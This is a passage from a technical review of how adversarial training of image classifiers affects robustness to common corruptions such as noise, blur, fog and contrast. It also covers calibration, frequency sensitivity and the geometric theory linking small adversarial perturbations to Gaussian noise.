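Finding the worst image inside an LPIPS ball takes a lot of computation, because projecting back onto the ball has no simple formula. Kireev and colleagues therefore developed relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), which adds perturbations to the input and directly to the activations of several layers, and keeps each within its own L2 ball. The perturbed activations don't have to be ones that a real change to the image could produce. With this relaxation, one gradient step is enough. On CIFAR-10, training with RLAT took 1.8 hours on one GPU, compared with 1.3 for L2 or L-infinity training and 0.8 for ordinary training.

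On CIFAR-10-C, RLAT scored 84.1% with the ResNet-18, 0.7 points above L2 training, and 85.9% with the wide network, 0.4 points above. On ImageNet-100-C it scored 48.8%, also 0.4 points above L2 training.

Differences this small could come from the random seed. Kireev and colleagues report variation across seeds only for RLAT on CIFAR-10, where three seeds averaged 84.0% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If L2 and L-infinity training vary by the same amount, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. L2's lead of 0.7 points over L-infinity is more than twice that and appears on both CIFAR-10 networks, so it is probably real. RLAT's lead over L2 is less certain because on the wide network it is only slightly larger than the expected variation. The paper gives no estimate of this variation for ImageNet-100.

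### The small gain on ImageNet-100

Kireev and colleagues call adversarial training with a well-chosen radius a "strong baseline" on both datasets. The claim fits CIFAR-10, where L2 training removed about a third of the errors on corrupted images. On ImageNet-100, L2 training raised corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 48.4%, removing fewer than 2% of the errors. L-infinity training raised it by 0.2 points, and AugMix without its consistency loss or any adversarial training raised it by 4.8 points.

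The scores by severity show where the small gain comes from. Fast PAT, in the last row, is an earlier form of adversarial training with LPIPS. Its creators supplied the model, a larger ResNet-50, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the others. All values are accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 86.6 | 70.9 | 58.7 | 47.3 | 35.2 | 25.4 |
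| L-infinity, 0.05/255 | 86.5 | 70.6 | 57.9 | 46.5 | 36.2 | 27.4 |
| L2, 0.05 | 86.3 | 70.1 | 58.3 | 47.8 | 37.0 | 27.9 |
| Fast PAT | 71.5 | 61.7 | 52.7 | 45.7 | 36.6 | 29.1 |

On ImageNet-100, L2 training made the network slightly worse on mild corruptions and better on severe ones, with a gain of 2.5 points at severity 5. On CIFAR-10, it helped at every severity, with gains ranging from 3.5 points at severity 1 to 13.9 at severity 5. The five ImageNet-100 scores for L2 average 48.2%, not the reported 48.4%, so the true average gain may be closer to 0.7 points than 0.9.

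Fast PAT is an extreme case of the same trade-off. Its accuracy on clean images is 15 points lower than that of ordinary training, but its accuracy at severity 5 is the highest in the table. A user who expects mostly severe corruption might reasonably accept a larger radius than the one with the best average score.

The best radii on ImageNet-100 are tiny. The best L-infinity radius is 0.05/255, a twentieth of the step between adjacent pixel values in an 8-bit image. The best radius on CIFAR-10 is 20 times larger, and the 4/255 used by the ImageNet leaderboard is 80 times larger. An L2 radius of 0.05, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, changes each value by about 0.03/255. Training at these radii is close to ordinary training, so a small effect is not surprising.

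Kireev and colleagues used the released test files, whose JPEG compression might hide some benefit, as it did for Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network. But compression cannot be the whole explanation, because Kireev and colleagues gained 7.7 points on the same files by adding Gaussian noise to half of the training images.

The gain largely did not extend to other kinds of unusual image. Kireev and colleagues also tested the ImageNet-100 models on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of the classes. Ordinary, L2 and L-infinity training all scored 33.2%. On ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs chosen because they are hard to classify, L2 training scored 5.5% and ordinary training 5.9%. On Stylized ImageNet, where style transfer replaces the textures, L2 training was 1.1 points ahead.

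### Clean, adversarial and corruption accuracy

Kireev and colleagues explain the fall at large radii by the loss of clean accuracy: once a network gets worse at classifying clean images, it also gets worse at classifying corrupted ones. To test this, write corruption accuracy C as clean accuracy A multiplied by R, the ratio of corruption accuracy to clean accuracy:

$$C(\varepsilon)=A(\varepsilon)\,R(\varepsilon), \qquad \frac{C'}{C}=\frac{A'}{A}+\frac{R'}{R}$$

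The primes denote derivatives with respect to the radius. Corruption accuracy rises as long as R grows by a larger percentage than A shrinks, and it peaks where these percentages are equal.

On CIFAR-10, L2 training at radius 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 95.1% to 93.6%, a relative loss of 1.6%, and raised R from 0.78 to 0.89, a relative gain of 14%. Kireev and colleagues report clean accuracy only at the best radius, but accuracy on brightened images can serve as a proxy at the other radii, because it was less than two points below clean accuracy for both ordinary training and L2 training at 0.1.

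| L2 radius | Brightened images | All corruptions | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 93.3 | 74.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 93.0 | 81.9 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 92.0 | 83.4 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 90.2 | 82.9 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 85.4 | 79.4 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 79.0 | 73.7 | 0.93 |

The ratio never falls as the radius grows, but nearly all of its improvement comes by a radius of 0.1. Most of the drop in accuracy on brightened images happens beyond that radius. At a radius of 1, the network is less sensitive to corruption than at 0.1, but it is so much worse at easy images that the average drops by almost ten points. This supports Kireev and colleagues' explanation for the average. The explanation does not hold for every corruption, since accuracy on foggy and reduced-contrast images falls even at the smallest radius.

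On ImageNet-100, L2 training raised the ratio R only from 0.55 to 0.56. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* similarly found a nearly constant ratio for ImageNet models across radii. If R stays constant, any radius large enough to reduce clean accuracy also reduces corruption accuracy.

Resistance to attack requires much larger radii. Kireev and colleagues' L2 model, trained at 0.1, resisted L2 perturbations of up to 0.5 much better than an ordinary network did, but they warn that the most attack-resistant model is not the best one for corruptions. *SORA* gives more recent CIFAR-10 figures for how much a large L-infinity radius lowers clean accuracy. The models below were trained with the paper's single-step method, which varies the step size to avoid catastrophic overfitting.

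| L-infinity training radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a ten-step attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | 87.9 | 66.9 |
| 8/255 | 79.9 | 48.6 |
| 12/255 | 72.2 | 37.3 |
| 16/255 | 67.7 | 27.1 |

The attack apparently grows with the training radius, so the last column does not show that training at a larger radius weakens a model against a fixed attack. The clean accuracies can be compared directly. At 12/255, clean accuracy is 72.2%, lower than the 74.6% that Kireev and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 achieved on corrupted images. A model trained at that radius would therefore have to do better on corrupted images than on clean ones to match an ordinary network. The best L-infinity radius for corruptions, 1/255, is a quarter of the smallest radius in the table.

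How much clean accuracy falls as the radius grows also depends on the data. On biomedical images, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* found only slightly lower accuracy at 8/255 than at 4/255, whereas the *SORA* models lost eight points on CIFAR-10 over the same range. The best radius for CIFAR-10, which is too large for ImageNet-100, may therefore be too small for some other datasets.

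The corruption scores by radius for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 all come from one group, most from single training runs. The code release by Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) includes the models from their main tables and the scores for each corruption and severity, so other researchers can check the reported scores without retraining.

### Calibration

A classifier also reports how confident it is in each prediction. It is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. To measure this, Kireev and colleagues sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

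$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{15}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\rvert$$

Bin b holds n_b of the n predictions, with accuracy acc_b and average confidence conf_b. They also measured the error after temperature rescaling, which divides the network's outputs by one constant before converting them to probabilities. This changes the confidences but not the predicted classes. They chose the constant using only clean images.

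| Dataset | Training | ECE on corrupted images | After rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 16.6 | 11.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 1/255 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.1 | 10.5 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | Ordinary | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | L-infinity, 0.05/255 | 12.4 | 10.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | L2, 0.05 | 9.4 | 6.5 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut the error on corrupted images by more than a third with either norm. It made calibration slightly worse on clean images, where the error rose from 2.9% to 3.7% with L2 training and 3.9% with L-infinity.

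The improvement in calibration seems to come from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. All the CIFAR-10 models were overconfident. If they were overconfident in every bin, average confidence equals accuracy plus calibration error, which gives about 91% for the ordinary network and 94% for the L2 one. By this estimate, L2 training raised confidence, but it raised accuracy more.

Calibration error kept falling in both norms as the radius grew, even after corruption accuracy had peaked. This does not justify choosing a large radius because, as Kireev and colleagues point out, a classifier that gives every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration error can only help to choose between radii with similar accuracy.

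The benefit largely disappears on ImageNet-100. L2 training lowered calibration error by 0.6 points compared with ordinary training before rescaling, but after rescaling, the two networks had almost the same error. L-infinity training made calibration worse both before and after rescaling, although it barely changed accuracy. Rescaling needs only clean images and no retraining, and it reduced the ordinary network's calibration error far more than L2 training did.

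## Results by corruption type and image frequency

Kireev and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 at a range of L2 radii. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was highest at a radius of 0.1, but only three of the fifteen corruptions (defocus, motion and zoom blur) had their highest accuracy at that radius. Accuracy on the three noises, glass blur and pixelation was higher at larger radii. Accuracy on fog, contrast and brightness was highest with no adversarial training. The table gives the accuracies in per cent, and the last column covers their full grid.

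| Corruption | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | Best radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 | 0.2 |
| Impulse noise | 51.5 | 58.7 | 75.1 | 79.7 | 75.0 | 0.5 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 | 0.2 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 84.4 | 86.9 | 79.7 | 71.5 | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| JPEG | 79.3 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 | 0.08 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 | 0 |
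| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 | 0 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 | 0 |

At a radius of 0.1, accuracy rose by 36 points on Gaussian noise but fell by 11 points on fog and 13 on contrast. Clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, so a general loss of accuracy cannot explain the drops on fog and contrast.

A smaller radius does not avoid the trade-off. Even at 0.01, contrast loses four points and fog almost two. Reducing the radius from 0.1 to 0.05 recovers 3.3 points on fog and 2.4 on contrast but loses 7.4 on Gaussian noise and 8.7 on impulse noise.

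Fog and contrast also have a large effect on average accuracy. Over the other thirteen corruptions, accuracy rises from about 73.5% with ordinary training to 85.7% at a radius of 0.15, and is still 77.4% at a radius of 1. Average accuracy on fog and contrast falls from 82.5% with ordinary training to 49.1% at a radius of 1. Training at a radius of 1 does worse than ordinary training on the full benchmark only because of these two corruptions.

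Averaging within the four groups also hides losses on individual corruptions. Kireev and colleagues write that L2 training helps with every group, but under the usual grouping their scores for weather fall slightly, from 86.3% to 85.8%. Gains on snow and frost nearly cancel the loss on fog.

Their learned-distance method, RLAT, does not reverse the losses either. It scored 76.7% on fog and 62.6% on contrast, both about one percentage point below L2 training. Its small average lead comes mainly from noise and glass blur.

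### Fourier sensitivity maps

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues proposed in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) that the results depend on image frequency. Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns, and the Fourier transform calculates how strong each pattern is. A low-frequency wave changes slowly across the image, like a gradient in the sky. At the highest frequencies, neighbouring pixels alternate between light and dark. Outlines and large shapes depend mostly on low frequencies, and fine texture on high ones.

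To measure a network's sensitivity to one frequency, Yin and colleagues add a single wave to a test image X:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

U_{i,j} is a wave with vertical and horizontal frequencies i and j, scaled to an L2 length of 1. The number v sets the size of the perturbation, and r is randomly +1 or −1. The method perturbs each colour channel independently. It measures the network's error rate over many images for each wave, then plots the rates for all pairs (i, j) as a map with low frequencies at the centre. Unlike an attack, it does not use the network's gradient.

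On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used perturbations of length 4, similar to moderate Gaussian noise, and 1,000 test images. They mapped three wide residual networks:

- The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies.
- The noise-trained network made far fewer errors at high frequencies, but the small low-error area at the centre of its map had shrunk.
- The adversarially trained network showed the same two changes. Its scores on individual corruptions match those of the public L-infinity network that Ford and colleagues tested, so it is probably the same one.

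Yin and colleagues checked the maps with random noise of length 8, filtered to certain frequencies. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, which lie in a block three wide at the centre of the map, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two networks. Those two did much better than the ordinary network on high-frequency noise.

Adversarial training probably has this effect because natural images contain little high-frequency energy. A small perturbation can therefore erase or reverse a fine pattern but barely alter a broad one, so a network trained on such perturbations has to rely more on broad patterns. Ordinary networks do use fine patterns. Yin and colleagues trained and tested an ImageNet network on images with only high frequencies left, and it classified more than half of them correctly, although a person could hardly see anything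 in them.

The perturbations that PGD found were spread evenly over all frequencies when it attacked the ordinary network, but were mostly low-frequency, as natural images are, when it attacked the adversarially trained one.

### The frequencies of fog, contrast and noise

Yin and colleagues classify a corruption by the difference between the corrupted image and the clean one. For contrast, a short calculation gives this difference. Reducing contrast moves every pixel towards the image's mean m by a factor c below 1:

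$$C(X) = m + c\,(X-m), \qquad C(X)-X = -(1-c)(X-m)$$

Reducing contrast subtracts a faint copy of the image from the original. This change has the same mix of frequencies as the image, apart from the uniform component, so it is mostly low-frequency. Fog adds a haze that varies slowly across the image and also reduces contrast.

Independent noise has the same expected energy at every frequency. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 frequencies per colour channel, and the three-by-three block at the centre of the map contains nine of them, so less than 1% of the energy of Gaussian noise falls there. Noise is therefore a high-frequency change compared with a natural image.

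Blur is easy to misclassify because a blurred image contains mostly low frequencies, while its difference from the clean image is the high-frequency detail that blurring removed. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) classifies Gaussian blur as a low-frequency corruption, whereas Yin and colleagues classify it as high-frequency. The paper's "adversarial" fine-tuning uses blurred or noisy images rather than worst-case perturbations, so its results provide little evidence about the training radius.

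### How well frequency predicts the results

If reliance on low frequencies causes the losses on fog and contrast, a network forced to use low frequencies should show the same losses without adversarial training. Yin and colleagues tested this by training networks with a fixed filter applied to every input image. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies, and a high-pass filter removes low ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

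| Images | Ordinary | Adversarial | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 96.3 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 53.7 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 68.8 | 60.0 | 36.2 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 87.7 | 47.4 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.6 | 90.6 | 74.9 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 85.3 | 91.6 | 62.3 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 92.8 |
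| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 78.1 |

The low-pass filter helped and hurt nearly the same corruptions as adversarial training. It helped less with noise, probably because it keeps 22% of the frequencies and therefore lets through about 22% of the noise energy. The high-pass filter hurt performance much more on noise and blur than on fog and contrast.

The ImageNet results are stronger evidence because the high-pass filter raised accuracy there, from 57.2% to 64.6% on fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% on contrast. The low-pass filter lowered it to 40.3% and 34.7%, respectively.

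Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, biased networks toward low or high frequencies without filtering the images. They did this by penalising the network's Jacobian, the derivatives of its outputs with respect to the pixels. On four image datasets, a low-frequency bias improved robustness to high-frequency corruptions and reduced it for low-frequency ones, while a high-frequency bias did the reverse.

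Several later studies also find that adversarially trained networks depend on low frequencies. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports this for CIFAR models, and *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) does so for ImageNet models. In *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022), the low-frequency share of the first layer's activations rises during adversarial training.

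*Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (Saikia, Schmid and Brox, 2021) reports results for a robust ImageNet network whose losses follow roughly the expected order. On a scale where AlexNet's error on each corruption is 100, the network's error was 118 on fog, 104 on brightness and 111 on contrast, compared with 66, 57 and 71 for an ordinary ResNet-50. These were the three largest increases among the fifteen corruptions, and frost had the fourth largest. But the network also did worse on all three types of noise, and it improved only on glass blur and pixelation. Its error on clean images was 46.2%, nearly twice the ordinary network's 23.9%, which means that much of the added error on corrupted images had nothing to do with frequency.

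Frequency predicts the CIFAR-10 results less well for frost and brightness, which Saikia and colleagues group with fog and contrast as low-frequency corruptions. In Kireev and colleagues' sweep, adversarial training at a radius of 0.1 raised accuracy on frost by six points and lowered accuracy on brightness by only about one. Accuracy on frost fell below that of ordinary training only at a radius of 0.5.

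Fog and contrast also both shrink the differences between pixels that make an object visible. A network that has learned to ignore small changes might ignore a faint object as well. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why accuracy suffers much less on brightness, which mostly preserves those differences, than on contrast.

The contrast loss also depends on the ordinary network used for comparison. The ordinary network scored 82.3% on contrast in Yin and colleagues' paper and 92.2% in Ford and colleagues' paper. The robust network scored 77.0% in both, so the loss is about 5 points in the first paper and 15 in the second. The fog loss is more reliable because it is about 17 points in both papers.

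In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) attacked leading ImageNet defences from a 2017 competition using only low frequencies. The adversarially trained defences were about as vulnerable as undefended networks. This complicates the idea that robust networks simply use low frequencies well, but it is consistent with the maps, since a network that relies on low frequencies can be attacked by changing them.

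*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) measures the range of frequencies in which added noise prevents recognition. This range is about one octave (a doubling of frequency) for people and two to four times as wide for networks. Adversarial training widened it further. This result is harder to reconcile with a plain shift towards low frequencies, which would have moved the range without widening it. The range may extend at the low end by more than it shrinks at the high end.

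### Frequency bias by radius and norm

No one seems to have published sensitivity maps for the same network trained at several radii. The frequency analysis in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses only one L-infinity radius per dataset, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The best evidence on radius is therefore indirect. In Kireev and colleagues' sweep, accuracy on fog and contrast falls with each increase in radius.

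A rough explanation is that a perturbation of norm ε can cancel any frequency component of the image whose norm is below ε. In natural images, these components get weaker as frequency rises, so a small ε can cancel only the finest patterns. A larger ε can also cancel broader ones, which leaves the network fewer frequencies to rely on. This explanation treats frequencies separately, which real networks do not do, but it fits the steady loss of accuracy on fog.

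The 2026 analysis also offers a possible reason why adversarial training helps less on ImageNet. It finds that an ordinary ImageNet vision transformer relies less on high frequencies than an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. If that also holds for the ResNet-18 in the sweep, adversarial training had less of this reliance to remove. This is weak evidence because the two networks compared differ in architecture as well as dataset.

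It is unclear whether the norm matters separately from the radius. *Towards Defending Multiple $\ell_p$-norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (2020) compares error maps by frequency for ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different norms. The L2 network was more sensitive to high frequencies, and the L-infinity network was more robust to middle ones. The paper also describes the L2 network as less sensitive to some low frequencies, but the evidence it cites is a smaller low-error area at the centre of the map, which would normally mean greater sensitivity.

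With one network per norm, these maps cannot separate the norm from the size of the ball. For a single wave covering the whole image, the conversion between the norms is nearly the same at every frequency:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \approx \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\sqrt{d/2}$$

Neither ball therefore favours high or low frequencies in itself. On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity radius of 8/255 allows waves with an L2 norm of up to about 1.2, compared with 0.5 for the benchmark L2 radius. A network trained at the benchmark L-infinity radius should suppress more frequencies than one trained at the L2 radius, simply because its ball allows larger waves.

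*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) reports related evidence on shape bias, the tendency to recognise objects by shape rather than texture. Among adversarially trained ImageNet models, generalisation first rises and then falls as shape bias increases, apparently in step with the training radius. The trends for L2 and L-infinity models do not differ notably. Shape bias differs from frequency sensitivity, so a direct test would still need frequency-sensitivity maps of L2 and L-infinity networks trained at several matched perturbation sizes.

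### Attempts to repair the loss on fog

Training on low-frequency noise did not protect a network against fog, so frequency is not all that matters. Yin and colleagues measured how strongly fog changes each frequency, then trained a network with random noise that matched those strengths. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at severity 1 and from 74.3% to 46.3% at severity 5. The drop at severity 5 is almost as large as the drop from adversarial training.

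Yin and colleagues suggest that low frequencies are harder for the network to ignore than high ones because natural images carry so much of their information at low frequencies. The noise is random, while real fog also fades the object, so two corruptions can have the same average spectrum and still require the network to learn different things.

Contrast augmentation worked better. Saikia and colleagues fine-tuned an AugMix-trained ImageNet-100 network on images with altered contrast. Its accuracy improved on fog, frost and brightness, none of which was in the fine-tuning, and on some noise corruptions, but fell on blur. The mean error on corrupted images fell from 40.9% to 39.1%, and clean error stayed at 11.8%. Because the network was fine-tuned on contrast changes, its contrast score no longer measures performance on an unseen corruption.

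They then combined two networks by averaging their predicted probabilities. One had the contrast fine-tuning, and the other had fine-tuning on noise and blur, along with a penalty on rapid variation in its first layer's output, to make it robust to high-frequency corruptions. The table compares the errors, in per cent, on ImageNet-100.

| Model | Clean error | Mean corruption error |
| --- | --- | --- |
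| High-frequency specialist | 16.0 | 31.5 |
| Contrast specialist | 11.8 | 39.1 |
| Both specialists | 11.7 | 25.9 |
| Two networks trained on all the augmentations | 11.0 | 29.0 |

The comparison with the last row matters because averaging any two networks tends to help. The specialists' error rate was still about three points lower on corrupted images, though 0.7 points higher on clean ones.

Saikia and colleagues also tested larger versions on DAWN, a set of real traffic photographs taken in bad weather. The specialists misclassified 17.7% of objects in fog, compared with 19.0% for a pair without specialisation and 26.3% for a network with standard augmentation. But the specialists were slightly worse than the unspecialised pair at finding objects in foggy scenes. Neither specialist used adversarial training, so we don't yet know whether a network adversarially trained at a small radius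 could replace the high-frequency one.

Other remedies act on a single network. *Robust Learning with Frequency Domain Regularization* (2020) suppresses some frequencies inside the network and reports better results on fog, contrast and impulse noise. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) instead changes the attack, weighting its perturbations towards either low or high frequencies. Favouring low frequencies gave more adversarial robustness but lower clean accuracy, while favouring high frequencies gave better clean accuracy on every dataset except CIFAR-10. Weighting the attack towards high frequencies might therefore preserve some of the information a network needs in fog, but clean and adversarial accuracy alone cannot show whether it does.

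In Kireev and colleagues' results, a form of adversarial training called AdvProp nearly avoids the drop in accuracy on fog. AdvProp trains on both clean and adversarial images, with separate normalisation layers for each, and uses only the layers for clean images at test time. On CIFAR-10-C it scored 88.2% on fog, almost the same as ordinary training, and 68.6% on contrast, five points above L2 training but eight below ordinary training. On Gaussian noise it scored 77.0%, six points below L2 training.

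## Theory linking small worst-case perturbations to large random ones

Frequency bias helps explain which corruptions adversarial training helps with, but not how training within a radius of 0.1 can help with images dozens of times farther away. For Gaussian noise, there is a geometric explanation. A long random perturbation moves an image only a short way in any one direction, so little of its length moves the image towards a wrong answer.

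### The half-space relation

Ford and colleagues made this argument in 2019, crediting earlier work by Fawzi and co-workers. Let x be a clean image that the network classifies correctly, and assume that noise never changes the true label. The error set contains all altered images that the network misclassifies, and ρ is the L2 distance from x to the nearest one.

Suppose the boundary of the error set is flat, as it is for a linear classifier with two classes. The error set is then a half-space, everything on the far side of a plane. Let u be the vector of length 1 that points from x straight towards the plane. A perturbation δ causes an error only if u·δ, the distance it moves the image in that direction, is greater than ρ. The rest of δ moves the image parallel to the plane, which doesn't affect whether there is an error.

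If δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value, u·δ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The error rate in noise, μ, is therefore

$$\mu = P(u\cdot\delta > \rho) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ is negative for any error rate below one half, which makes ρ positive.

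Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier with a 1% error rate under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33σ, or about 0.23, from the clean image. On a CIFAR-10 image, this noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, so a typical noisy image is about 24 times farther from the clean image than the nearest error is. In three dimensions, the noise would have a typical length of only about 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error.

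By the same formula, training with a small radius could greatly reduce the error rate. If training moves the boundary out by 0.1, from 0.23 to 0.33, the error rate falls from 1% to Φ(−3.33), or about 0.04%. The shift of 0.1 is tiny compared with the length of the noise vector, but it equals one standard deviation of the noise in the direction of the boundary. The table repeats the calculation for σ = 0.04 and σ = 0.10, roughly the mildest and most severe Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C.

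| Error rate before the shift | After, σ = 0.04 | After, σ = 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.6% | 16% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 10% | 0.008% | 1.1% |
| 1% | below 0.0001% | 0.04% |

In the sweep by Kireev and colleagues, L2 adversarial training with a perturbation size of 0.1 lowered the error rate on Gaussian noise from 53% to 17%. This is compatible with the decision boundary shifting by about 0.1, although the benchmark averages over images at very different distances from the boundary.

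The results fit the flat-boundary account less well at a radius of 0.01. Moving flat boundaries out by 0.01 could lower the benchmark's error rate on Gaussian noise by at most about six points, whatever the mix of images, but training at that radius lowered it by 12.5 points. Either training moved the boundaries by more than 0.01 or the boundaries are not flat. Training could well have moved them further, because its objective penalises errors inside the ball but does not keep the boundary at the ball's edge.

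### How closely real networks follow it

A neural network's decision boundary is not a plane, so Ford and colleagues checked the relation on real networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with PGD. If the boundary were a plane, the nearest error would be 2.33 times that noise level away, and for most images the measured distance was close to this. The relation held for ordinary and noise-trained networks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

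The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the half-space relation. It was less robust to noise than the relation predicts from the distance to its nearest errors. Some of the deviation could come from the attack, since PGD can overestimate that distance.

One of Ford and colleagues' examples shows why the relation works as well as it does. With noise of σ = 0.05, the error rate was about 1.7%. The relation then predicts that the nearest error is 0.11 from the clean image, and PGD found one at 0.12. They then averaged many of the misclassified noisy copies. Each copy was about 2.8 away from the clean image, but their average was only 0.33 away, and the network still misclassified it. Averaging cancels whatever differs between the copies, so the noise in them must have had a direction in common.

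The relation fits a picture of a panda less well. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the relation predicts that the nearest image with that label is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack targeting the label found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024. If the errors filled a half-space at that distance, it would contain 38% of the noisy copies. So either the network mislabels far more than 0.1% of the noisy copies when all wrong labels are counted, or the nearest error lies in a region much narrower than a half-space.

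Ford and colleagues also tested several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken. These defences had made errors harder for an attack to find but had not moved them farther from the input. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, as one would expect if that accuracy depends on the actual distance to the nearest error.

### What holds for any classifier

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, requires no assumption about the shape of the boundary. It concerns distances from the noisy images, however, rather than from the clean one. Let μ be the share of noisy copies of x that the classifier gets wrong, and let ρ_med be the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error. If μ is below one half, then for any classifier

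$$\rho_{\text{med}} \;\le\; -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The bound follows from how fast a set must grow when all the points near it are added. If noise lands in the error set with probability μ, it lands within a distance t of that set with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ). When t is the median distance to the set, the probability of landing within t is one half, which gives the bound. Half-spaces grow most slowly, so the two sides of the bound are equal when the error set is a half-space.

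Read in the other direction, the inequality limits the error rate:

$$\mu \;\le\; \Phi\left(-\frac{\rho_{\text{med}}}{\sigma}\right)$$

If at least half of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1 are 0.23 or more away from every error, the error rate in that noise cannot exceed 1%. Robustness to small perturbations of noisy images therefore guarantees accuracy on those images.

Adversarial training aims for robustness around clean images, which does not guarantee robustness to large random noise. For example, a classifier could be right everywhere within a distance of 1 from a clean image and wrong everywhere else. It would resist any attack of length 0.1 but misclassify virtually every noisy copy at σ = 0.1, because those copies are about 5.5 away from the clean image. Small-radius training can help with noise only because real networks do not have error sets like this.

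To measure how close networks come to the bound, Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and attacked each copy with 200 steps of PGD. All five networks they tested, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, were close to the bound. Such a network can greatly increase the distance from noisy images to the nearest error only by making fewer errors in noise. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improved robustness to small perturbations on CIFAR-10 mainly by reducing errors in noise. PGD can overestimate the distance to the nearest error, so the networks may be somewhat farther below the bound than measured.

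Even a low error rate in noise implies a small distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.1 and found that about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least 0.1% under the same noise. By the inequality, at least half of the noisy copies of each of those images are within 0.31 of an error, which is less than the benchmark L2 radius of 0.5.

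Half-spaces are also the worst case for randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent class. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes how the vote leads to a guaranteed L2 radius. With two classes, that radius is again −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where μ is the share of votes for the wrong class. A 99% vote at σ = 0.1 guarantees a radius of 0.23. This guarantee applies only to the vote, and the underlying network may still make errors much closer to the image when it classifies a single input.

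### The MNIST exception

Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST model is an exception to the pattern, since it does worse in noise than an ordinary model. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat. If the model thresholds pixels halfway between black and white, a black pixel can change by up to 0.5 without effect. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 exceeds that on about one black pixel in twenty, so it turns dozens of background pixels white in a typical digit.

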